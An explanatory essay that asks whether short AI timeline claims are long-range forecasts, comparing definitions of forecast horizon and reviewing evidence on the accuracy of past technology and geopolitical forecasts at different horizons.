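# Are short AI timeline claims long-range forecasts?

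## What do short AI timeline claims say, and when is a forecast long-range?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Some forecasters expect AI to transform the economy and society within ten years. Critics answer that people have a poor record of forecasting the distant future, and they can point to technology predictions from the 1960s that never came true. Defenders reply that a claim about the next few years is a different kind of forecast and will soon be proved right or wrong. Much of the dispute is about what counts as "long-range", a term with no agreed meaning.

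A current example comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The term roughly means AI so good at AI research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that a larger event, the arrival of "top-expert-dominating AI", will happen before 2028. Such AI would beat the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. When the update was published, the end of 2027 was less than fourteen months away.

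Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it did historically, and guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Other close observers read the same report more cautiously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

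### Which event?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a broader term for AI that can do almost all the cognitive work a person can do, although forecasters define it differently. Top-expert-dominating AI would more than meet this definition. A superhuman AI researcher might not, because it could be excellent at AI research but mediocre at law or medicine.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, used this definition to explain its AI funding in 2016, but found that most readers imagined too small a change. To correct this, Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black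 Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. People who speak of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean a much smaller change.

AGI and transformative AI differ in kind as well as scale. According to *Transformative AI*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, AGI refers to what a system can do and transformative AI to what happens to the world as a result. The two can come years apart. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an earlier scenario from the same forecasting group, predicted in April 2025 that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. The group has therefore made a claim about ability that can be checked in about a year and a claim about effects that runs to 2035. Whether "the AI Futures Project's forecast" is long-range depends on which claim is meant.

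Mowshowitz lists half a dozen things that people might be timing, including a system with particular capabilities, an impact in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Evidence about one of these may be poor evidence about another. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes this point against the November forecast. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, but people with long timelines usually doubt a later step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at nearly everything, because they think it depends on outside constraints such as collecting data in other fields. The report gives someone who already held that view no reason to abandon it.

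### Horizon and resolution

The forecast horizon is the calendar time between making a forecast and the date it is about. IBF's *Forecast Horizon*, a business-forecasting glossary entry, gives a simple example: a forecast that a firm prepares two months ahead has a two-month horizon. Forecasts of the same event can have different horizons. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of being developed by 2036, which was then a twenty-year forecast. Anyone who repeats that figure today makes a ten-year forecast. If the later forecast is better, it is because people have learned more in the meantime and fewer years remain in which something unforeseen can happen.

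A forecast resolves when people can judge it true or false by criteria fixed in advance. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy of old forecasts, Luke Muehlhauser gave good and bad examples. A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against measurements. A 1964 forecast was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count, and the forecast's wording doesn't settle this.

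Transformative AI has some of the same problems. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), compared several definitions and found it far from obvious what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would consist of. Muehlhauser says the full impact need not arrive within the period he has in mind, as long as it is more or less locked in. It could be hard to tell whether that condition held.

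A forecast with a near date can still be hard to judge. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher depends on how a company would choose between all its human researchers and all its AI, a choice no company is likely to face. At the end of 2027, we may still disagree about what a company would have chosen. Forecasters can avoid this problem by naming judges in advance, but the forecast then becomes partly a forecast of what the judges will think. Muehlhauser's Open Philanthropy review cites a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether a disputed nuclear technology would prove effective before 2019. Its writers named two people to settle the question and three physicists to decide if those two disagreed. Whether short timeline claims will soon be tested, as their defenders promise, therefore depends as much on the wording of the claims as on their dates.

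### The near part and the far part of a timeline

A careful timeline is a probability distribution over possible dates, though people often quote a single year. Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 75% by the end of 2046, with the remaining 25% for later dates or never. This one timeline contains forecasts with horizons of two, six and twenty years. The record of two-year forecasts is relevant to the 20% figure, and the record of forecasts made decades ahead is relevant to the 75% figure.

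The single year quoted in headlines may also be a different point on the probability curve from the one readers assume. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' mode, the single most likely year. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a note added in November 2025 that their medians, the dates by which they thought arrival as likely as not, were somewhat later. The median falls later than the mode when the distribution has a long tail of later years, because each of those years is less likely than the peak but their probabilities add up.

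The probabilities in a forecast must also sum to 100%. A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 therefore gives a 50% chance to it arriving later or never, and cannot claim to have no view about the far future. A sceptic who says AGI will not arrive before the end of 2036 is making a ten-year forecast, so if ten-year forecasts about AI deserve little trust, this one does too. A sceptic who argues from the weakness of forecasting has to argue for wide uncertainty, which usually leaves some probability on the next few years.

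A short timeline claim says that transformative AI or AGI is likely, or has a substantial chance, to arrive within ten years of the date of the claim. These two strengths of claim are easy to confuse. By April 2025, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) looks back on his March 2025 article, which made the weaker claim that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. If 2030 passes without AGI, the executives will have been wrong, but Todd's claim could still have been right, because events with a significant chance of happening often don't happen.

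### Where "long-range" begins

Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy counts a forecast as long-range if its horizon is ten years or more. The EA Forum's topic page *Long-range forecasting* says that people sometimes use the same cutoff, but that there is no generally agreed definition. Other fields use very different cutoffs.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert prediction, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which included forecasts for one to twenty-five years ahead. When he published, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the twenty-five-year ones. He told Muehlhauser that he therefore compared "short-term" forecasts, of one to two years, with "long-term" ones, mostly of three to five. His "long-term" meant the longest horizon for which he had a useful number of results, not the point at which prediction becomes difficult.

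Porter (2010), in *Technology foresight*, sorts studies of future technology into short (one to two years), mid-range (three to ten) and long (fifteen or more), leaving eleven to fourteen years unlabeled. His example of a long study is Proteus, a project that the US National Reconnaissance Office began in 1998 to imagine the world of 2020. Other sources draw the line very differently. A textbook chapter for managers, eCampusOntario's *3.3 Forecasting Horizons and Their Applications*, typically treats anything beyond two years as long-term. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, who studies whether people today can predictably affect the very distant future, calls the forecasts in Muehlhauser's survey "medium-term" in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). He gives a horizon of more than a century as an example of a truly long-term forecast, and uses "far future" to mean more than a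 thousand years from now.

The table places three AI claims on these scales. The three-year claim could be the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's expectation of superintelligence by 2030, as Mowshowitz reports it. The ten-year claim could be a forecast made today of transformative AI by 2036.

| Scale | Its cutoffs | Three-year AI claim | Seven-year AI claim | Ten-year AI claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCampusOntario | Long: over 2 years | Long | Long | Long |
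| Tetlock's 2005 study | Short: 1–2 years; long: mostly 3–5, a few longer | Long | Long | Long |
| Porter | Short: 1–2 years; mid-range: 3–10; long: 15 or more | Mid-range | Mid-range | Mid-range |
| Muehlhauser for Open Philanthropy | Long: 10 years or more | Not long | Not long | Long |
| Tarsney | Medium: 10 years or more; long: for example, over 100 | Not long | Not long | Medium |

A defender of short timelines who cites Muehlhauser's cutoff and a critic who cites Tetlock's can both classify the seven-year claim correctly, but the classification doesn't help either of them decide whether to believe it. The cutoffs mostly depend on what people wanted the forecasts for. The textbook's cutoff is meant for a firm planning new products and facilities. Researchers at the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI) in Washington found a similar pattern when they interviewed forecasters for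 US government agencies. Agencies that look less than five years ahead are preparing to respond quickly to technologies that are nearly ready or developing fast, while those that look five to twenty years ahead are mostly deciding what to fund.

There is no reason to think that a forecast suddenly gets worse when its horizon passes from nine years to ten. If distance matters, it presumably matters by degrees, so it would be useful to know how fast accuracy falls, and calling a forecast "long-range" doesn't help with that.

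An older marketing research paper, Armstrong's *Long-Range Forecasting For International Markets* (1968), suggests a way to measure a forecast's range by the amount of change expected instead of the number of years. Armstrong asked when a causal model, which forecasts from the forces thought to drive an outcome, would beat a naive projection of the past. He answered that it should do so in situations with "large changes", and gave long-range forecasting as one situation where a forecaster might expect them. On that reasoning, years matter because change accumulates over time. A claim that AI will remake the economy in seven years involves more change than most thirty-year forecasts, so its short horizon would not make it an ordinary short-range forecast.

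### The argument under test

The defenders' reply to the critics has a simple form:

1. The poor record of long-range forecasting comes from forecasts that people made decades ahead.
2. Short timeline claims concern dates less than ten years away.
3. Therefore the poor record is weak evidence about short timeline claims.

The best-known cases fit the first premise. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely in the last third of the century, a horizon of up to 33 years. Albright, in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely. The second premise is nearly true by definition, except for claims at exactly ten years and the later part of each forecaster's distribution.

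The step to the conclusion is weak because the old forecasts may have failed for reasons that had little to do with how far ahead they looked. Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy found that past forecasting exercises often used vague terms, seldom attached probabilities and in many cases had no concrete plan to check the results, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. A forecast about 2033 can have all of these flaws. If they explain the failures, the old record is evidence against any short timeline claim that shares them, and weaker evidence against one with clear terms, stated probabilities and a date for checking.

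Even if distance caused the failures of earlier long-range forecasts, five to ten years may already be far. The defenders contrast "decades" with "less than ten years" and assume that the second is near, but this depends on how accuracy declines. If it drops steeply over the first few years and then levels off, a seven-year forecast would have most of the faults of a thirty-year one. Tetlock's experts did do worse at three to five years than at one or two. If accuracy declines slowly and steadily, the defenders' argument is stronger. The objection applies to claims about the early 2030s, but largely not to the November forecast for 2027, because its horizon is so short.

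The conclusion may also be true without helping the defenders. Transformative AI may be hard to predict at any range, because nothing like it has happened before or because the only comparisons are the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In that case, we could learn little about a short timeline claim from either the failures of 1967 or the successes of short-range forecasters. Many of those successes concern matters such as elections and economic growth, where forecasters can start from how often similar things have happened in the past. They have no such starting point for an event with almost no precedents, whether they are looking one year ahead or thirty.

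## Why did forecasts made decades ahead fail, and was distance the cause?

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of a hundred innovations is useful for studying the effect of distance because every forecast on it had the same deadline, the year 2000. Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast passed if its average rating was at least "Okay", the grade for a good prediction that had come true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that about 45% passed. The experts gave some of their best ratings to the business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

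In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright divides the list into nine fields. The experts judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, but no more than half in any other field. All of the forecasts looked equally far ahead, so distance alone can't explain the difference. Albright attributes it to long-running trends in computing towards greater capability and lower cost, which continued after the forecasts were made. Kay (1998) explains the failures similarly in *The future is not what it used to be*. Anyone who in 1966 projected the past pace of change in transport, materials and drugs, as Kahn's institute did, would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Distance may still have played a part, because trends have more time to slow down over a longer period.

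Military forecasts show a similar gap. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about technologies for gathering and handling information, such as sensors, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

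That looks much better than Kahn and Wiener's record, but the test was in some ways easy. A technology passed if anyone in the world had a fully tested system, had put one on sale or was using one experimentally, even if it was rare. Kott and Perconti also dropped statements that were too vague to assess, and they didn't count important technologies the forecasters had missed. But they made the test harder by removing caveats such as "it is possible", which turned some cautious forecasts into flat predictions.

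AI is an information technology, but these results only weakly support AI timelines because many of the successful computing forecasts were broad. It is much easier to be right about "pervasive business use of computers" than about a particular machine by a particular year. Technology's effects on the world are harder still to forecast. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared half a century of American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. On that evidence, forecasts of transformative AI, which concern effects, deserve less trust than forecasts of AGI.

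### Seven per cent or nearly half?

The harshest of the reviews is by Dan Luu, who writes about computing. In 2022 he graded the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so that he could not pick the good or the bad ones himself. Three of them had made enough checkable predictions to earn a score:

- The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 right, or 7%.
- Patrick Dixon, who writes about business trends, got 8 of 79 right, or 10%.
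- The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right in the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read.

Kurzweil claimed 86% accuracy. Luu took the 59 predictions from the list that a business partner of Kurzweil's had cited to support that claim.

For comparison, Luu graded a 2004 blog post by the software engineer Steve Yegge and gave it 4.5 out of 9. Yegge was mostly predicting the next five to ten years, but that may not explain his better score, since Luu says the futurists' near-term predictions generally came nowhere near 50% either. A bigger weakness is that Luu chose Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, so the score is weak evidence about engineers in general.

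Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reached a much more favorable verdict. He commissioned Arb Research to grade technology predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories, not for being right. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. Karnofsky's percentages leave out the ambiguous predictions and near misses, but the last column below counts them as failures.

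| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, middle category left out | Right, middle category counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screens of their phones to read documents. Heinlein got only 1 right of the 17 harder predictions that Arb could settle. Most of the predictions in the table had no clear date, and Arb usually assumed that they looked as far ahead as the same author's dated ones. They are therefore better evidence about whether people can foresee what will be invented than about whether they can foresee when, and AI timelines are forecasts of when. Only 18 of the settled predictions were dated,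 difficult and purely about technology. The three writers got 11 of those right, which is a good score, but the sample is very small.

Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly about grading. Luu counts a near miss as a miss. He also refuses to grade a statement that something "may well" happen, or that an existing trend will get somewhat stronger, and he found examples of both among the predictions Arb had marked right. Graders can differ even when they use the same rule. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model re-grade one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model and Arb's graders gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions both had picked out, and the model was generally harsher.

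Kurzweil's apparent accuracy can also depend heavily on how ratings of his predictions are combined. Karnofsky calls Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", partly because of a project in which volunteers rated 105 of his predictions for 2019. About 12% of the votes were for "true". When Luu averaged the votes for each prediction, only three of the 105, or 3%, had an average closest to "true".

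Strict grading can't explain the whole gap. Even in the last column of the table, the three writers score far above 10%, and Luu accepts that they did significantly better than his futurists. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from how specific each prediction was. Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized computers had come true, but a vaguer prediction that computers would get smaller would have been right.

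Luu and Karnofsky also have different aims. Luu wants to know whose methods to trust, while Karnofsky is answering people who think nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. A hit rate of 40–50% on unobvious predictions is plenty for that purpose. He adds that past forecasters could be badly overconfident and still have had ideas that were reasonably likely to be right. If AI forecasts were about as good as Asimov's, the weaker short timeline claim, that AGI has a substantial chance of arriving by a given date, would be reasonable, but the stronger claim, that it almost certainly will, would be rash.

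Kahn and Wiener seem to have been overconfident. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90–95% of their hundred forecasts, each of which said that an innovation was very likely by 2000, but only about 45 came true. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but notes that they separately listed 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds "give or take a factor of five". That range allows probabilities of up to 83% for the less likely innovations, so Kahn and Wiener must have thought the main hundred likelier still.

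### What a hit rate leaves out

Kahn and Wiener are unusual in saying even this much about their confidence. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies of how accurate long-range forecasts are and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them. His reasons include the vague wording and weak incentives mentioned earlier, but some of the others apply even to clearly written forecasts that people tried hard to get right.

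Accuracy scores are hard to interpret when forecasters didn't state probabilities. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is an excellent result if they gave each one a 50% chance, but a terrible one if they gave each 90%. We also don't know how hard the predictions were. A forecaster can score 100% by predicting that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. To adjust for difficulty, a researcher would need to know what an ordinary educated person would have predicted at the time, or what simply extending the trend would have given, and this information is usually missing. We therefore can't tell from Kott and Perconti's 0.76 and Albright's 45% which group of forecasters was better.

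Even exact forecasts can be hard to check decades later. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

Muehlhauser also points out that very few studies can show why some forecasts did better than others, because the rest did not randomly assign forecasters to different methods. Luu's review has the same limitation. It relies on one careful reader's judgement of what went wrong, and a reader could easily blame a failed prediction on a flaw in reasoning that a lucky prediction shared.

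### Which causes need decades?

Subject to that caution, the table sorts Luu's causes by whether they depend on a long horizon. The last row, which is not from his list, covers changes in the world that a forecaster could not reasonably have known about.

| Cause of failure | Example | Does it need a long horizon? |
|---|---|---|
| Applying one big idea to everything | Paul Ehrlich, 1968: hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s | No |
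| Shallow knowledge of the field | Dixon, 1998: most homes in rich countries will have several phone numbers by 2005 | No |
| Rounding trends up | Kurzweil, 2001: within ten years, life expectancy will rise by more than a year every year | No, but the error can grow with time |
| Not reviewing past errors | Kurzweil, by 2016: the same change in life expectancy will come by 2029 | No, but feedback comes more slowly |
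| Unforeseen turning points and changes in what people want | Kahn and Wiener, 1967: automated grocery stores, which proved possible but unpopular | Mostly yes |

The first three examples all missed within about a dozen years, and other short-range forecasts failed too. Dixon predicted in a 1998 book that a scanner in the rubbish bin would reorder food automatically by 2000, that phone systems would recognise speech almost perfectly by 2005, and that typing would be obsolete for most purposes by 2008. Luu marked all three wrong. This weakens the first premise of the defenders' argument, that the poor record comes from forecasts made decades ahead, because a good part of the record Luu collected comes from forecasts of two to ten years.

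Most of these misses were about computing, the field in which Kahn and Wiener did so well. So choosing a field with strong trends isn't enough to make a forecast accurate. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but wrong to conclude that families would want a lot of them, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly.

Rounding up is more complicated. When Kurzweil made his life expectancy forecast, he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life every year. According to Luu, the true figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. This was a mistake about 2001, and he could have corrected it at the time. But when a quantity grows exponentially, a small mistake about its growth rate makes the forecast more wrong every year. If a forecaster believes that something doubles every year when it really doubles every eighteen months,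 the forecast will be four times too high after six years and about a thousand times too high after thirty.

The number of doublings a forecast covers is a better measure of this danger than the number of years. Something that doubles every four months doubles fifteen times in five years, which would take thirty years for something that doubles every two years. A five-year forecast about a fast-moving part of AI can therefore leave as much room for this kind of error as a thirty-year forecast about a slower technology.

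The evidence on whether shallow knowledge made forecasts fail is mixed. Luu's best predictors knew their subjects well. He was particularly impressed by internal memos from the 1990s in which Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for software and might matter more than Windows. Wise, however, found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. Luu's evidence is weaker than Wise's because he picked his experts partly for having been right. He also gives a counterexample in Steve Ballmer, another Microsoft leader with excellent information, who said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. Deep knowledge may prevent silly mistakes without making people good at forecasting.

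A short horizon should help people learn from their errors. Someone who makes two-year forecasts can check ten rounds of them in twenty years, while Kahn, who died in 1983, never saw how his forecasts for 2000 turned out. But a short horizon only helps people who want to learn. Kurzweil used the same method in books and essays from 1990 to 2005, although most of his earlier predictions that could be checked had failed. After the famines Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s didn't come, he changed "1970s" in the opening of his book to "1970s and 1980s".

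The remaining cause of failure is what nobody could have known at the time. In passages that Muehlhauser quotes, Kahn and Wiener warned that the uncertainties are usually very great in any study that looks "more than five or ten years ahead", and that at least one historical turning point is likely over a period of decades. Of all the causes, this one depends most clearly on distance, and it is the one that defenders of short timelines can best claim to escape. But Kahn and Wiener thought this problem began at five to ten years, the range of many short timeline claims.

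### Do today's forecasters avoid the old mistakes?

Luu wrote his review partly to judge longtermists, people who give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future, many of whom work on AI. In an appendix, he argues that some of their forecasts repeat the old mistakes. He also criticises Karnofsky's defence of futurists because he thinks Karnofsky, much like Kurzweil, chose the more generous reading of each mixed result. Karnofsky's choices about near misses and about Kurzweil's votes were both on the generous side, though he published Arb's full data and invited readers to disagree.

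Luu also criticises "Bio Anchors", an Open Philanthropy report that estimates when there will be enough computing power for transformative AI, partly by comparison with evolution. Karnofsky summarised it as giving transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Luu objects that the answer depends heavily on how much cheaper computing will become. He says the model gives a 34% chance if computers stop improving after 2025 and 88% if computing power becomes free and unlimited. He also says someone without deep expertise in computer hardware picked the crucial figure "out of thin air".

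The hardware objection is weaker than it looks. Those two cases are close to the most extreme possible, and even the more pessimistic one leaves about a one-in-three chance, although Luu thinks that figure is too high. The objection also applies less to short timelines, because computers have less time to improve by 2032 than by 2100. Short timelines are still open to the general complaint that a detailed forecast can obscure its dependence on one uncertain guess. For example, the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 relies mainly on METR's report, and METR guessed how much of Anthropic's acceleration was due to AI.

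Defenders of recent AI forecasts can reasonably reply that these were made more carefully than the old futurists' predictions. Karnofsky points out that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein mostly made casual remarks, with no probabilities and little argument. Researchers at Open Philanthropy spent thousands of hours on their AI reports, considered objections and gave probabilities. Many had also done calibration training, which is practice in matching stated confidence to how often one is right. Some AI forecasters now also review their past predictions in public, as Todd did in 2026 with his article from the year before.

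These habits deal with some of the causes of failure better than others. Stating a probability makes overconfidence visible, so nobody will have to work out what today's forecasters meant, as Muehlhauser had to with Kahn and Wiener, but it doesn't make the probability a good one. Luu argues that a number helps only if it comes from an understanding of the evidence, and that adding a percentage to a badly reasoned forecast just makes it look more careful. Using percentages also doesn't stop a forecaster from seeing everything in terms of one big idea.

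Publishing errors helps more, because it deals directly with the failure to review them. Yegge reviewed his own 2004 predictions and graded himself lower than Luu had. But this works only if forecasters publish all their predictions. Luu notes that a person who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right can look like a prophet by mentioning only the 20.

Which predictions they got right also matters. Kurzweil's few successes were mostly unexciting, such as his 1999 prediction that the world economy would not have collapsed by 2019, and they did not support his theory of accelerating progress. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. As Luu says, someone using this method will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. An AI forecaster may likewise have an excellent record of predicting next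 year's test scores or company revenues without having shown any ability to predict when AI will transform the economy.

Distance was not the only cause of the old failures, and several of the other causes could just as easily affect a forecast for 2031. These reviews can't isolate the effect of distance because they compare different people making different kinds of prediction. A fairer test would grade the same forecasters by the same rule and vary only how far ahead they looked. In one small example of this, Kurzweil's 1999 predictions did noticeably better for 2009 than for 2019.

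## How fast does forecasters' accuracy fall as the horizon lengthens?

Much of the best evidence on how accuracy changes with the forecast horizon comes from Philip Tetlock, who ran the *Expert Political Judgment* study. Nearly all of it concerns world politics, but it gives some idea of whether accuracy declines gradually or drops suddenly beyond a certain horizon.

Researchers score probability forecasts for two separate skills. For example, suppose a forecaster estimates the chance that each of four countries will test a nuclear weapon within ten years: 80% for A, 60% for B, 30% for C and 10% for D. Only A and C test one in that time.

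AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the forecaster ranked the countries. If each country that tested a weapon is paired with each country that didn't, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the forecaster gave the higher probability to the country that tested. The forecaster did so in three of the four pairs (the exception is C and B), so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1.

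Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. The four probabilities add up to 1.8, so the forecaster expected about two tests, and there were two. A second forecaster who halved every probability would have the same ranking and so the same AUC, but would have expected only about one test. Four cases are far too few to judge calibration. With several hundred, we could check whether events the forecaster thought 80% likely happened about 80% of the time.

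### "Toward chance" five years out

Tetlock's 2005 book reported what *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) calls the first large-scale geopolitical forecasting exercise. He asked specialists about the future of some sixty countries. Each specialist covered four countries, two inside their field and two outside it, and about seventeen subjects per country. For each subject, they rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10. The outcomes might be that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. In an example from Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, they are economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

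Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy gives the average scores. The table also converts them into more familiar quantities, using Tetlock's guide to what the scores mean. Discrimination, like AUC, measures how well forecasters distinguish events that happen from those that don't.

| Forecasts | Calibration score (lower is better) | Typical gap between probability and frequency | Discrimination score (higher is better) | Share of variation in outcomes predicted |
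|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | 0.023 | 15 points | 0.027 | 16% |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years | 0.026 | 16 points | 0.021 | 13% |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years | 0.024 | 15 points | 0.023 | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years | 0.020 | 14 points | 0.021 | 13% |

Ten years later, in *Superforecasting*, a book with the journalist Dan Gardner, Tetlock wrote that in this research "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out". People sometimes cite the study as evidence that forecasting stops working at about five years. Muehlhauser checked the scores and found a smaller drop than he had assumed from the claim. Accuracy moved toward chance but was still some way from it. The experts lost about a fifth of their discrimination and almost none of their calibration, and the non-experts' calibration improved slightly.

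The small drop is only partly reassuring about five-year forecasts, because the experts' probabilities explained only about a sixth of the variation in outcomes even one or two years ahead. The experts also had trouble beating a simple rule that extrapolated from how often leaders, policies and economic indicators had changed before.

In the same passage of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock added that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. But his 2005 study had almost no ten-year results, so it could not have provided much evidence either way. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) says that the 2005 study did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, and that it had "no data bearing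 directly on that controversy". A critic who dismisses a seven-year AI forecast because "accuracy falls to chance after five years" is therefore citing a result that Tetlock did not find.

### The first year

Tetlock's next large study, the Good Judgment Project, ran forecasting tournaments for IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence. Most of the project's forecasts were for one to six months ahead, so they provide little direct evidence about AI timelines. However, Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy reproduces a chart from one of the project's unpublished reports that plots AUC against the time left before a question closed.

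About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance. The project's most accurate participants, called "superforecasters", did substantially better than chance that early, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Just before the question closed, both groups were nearly always right, presumably because the outcome was almost settled by then.

The same increase in horizon can therefore ruin one group's forecasts and barely affect another's. Muehlhauser cautiously suggests that the superforecasters' accuracy may go on declining "fairly slowly" beyond a year. That is possible, but the chart is weak evidence for it. Few of the project's questions stayed open for a year, so the scores at 375 days probably come from a small and perhaps unusual set. A seven-year forecast also has a horizon almost seven times as long. And the questions were mostly about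 world events, so superforecasters' accuracy could differ on AI.

Ordinary forecasters were near chance after one year, while Tetlock's earlier experts still had some skill at three to five years. Differences in the participants and the questions may explain the gap. Some events are much harder to foresee than others, so we shouldn't expect forecasting skill to run out after the same number of years in every case.

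### From five years to twenty-five

Tetlock also put longer-range questions to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and by 2022 he could score forecasts that reached up to 25 years ahead. Both groups considered about twenty countries that might seek nuclear weapons and estimated the probability that each would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered forty questions about whether particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

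These questions have the same form as an AI timeline. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, report the AUCs:

| Subject and forecasters | 5 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

All the forecasters were less accurate at the longer horizon, but the subject affected accuracy more than the horizon did. Generalists were better at judging which countries would get nuclear weapons within 25 years than anyone was at judging which borders would change within five. Nuclear specialists clearly beat the generalists on nuclear weapons, but people who had published on secession and border disputes did no better on borders than people who hadn't.

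The paper's Brier scores show more about when accuracy declined. A Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0, so lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

For border changes, the forecasters' average error score was 0.06 at five years, 0.07 at ten and 0.15 at 25. Part of this increase would occur even if their judgement did not worsen, because few borders change within five years and forecasters can score low on rare events by giving them all low probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues therefore compared the forecasters with a rule that gave every case the true overall frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. The rule scored 0.09, 0.11 and 0.17, so the forecasters' error was about a third smaller than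 the rule's at five and ten years but only about an eighth smaller at 25.

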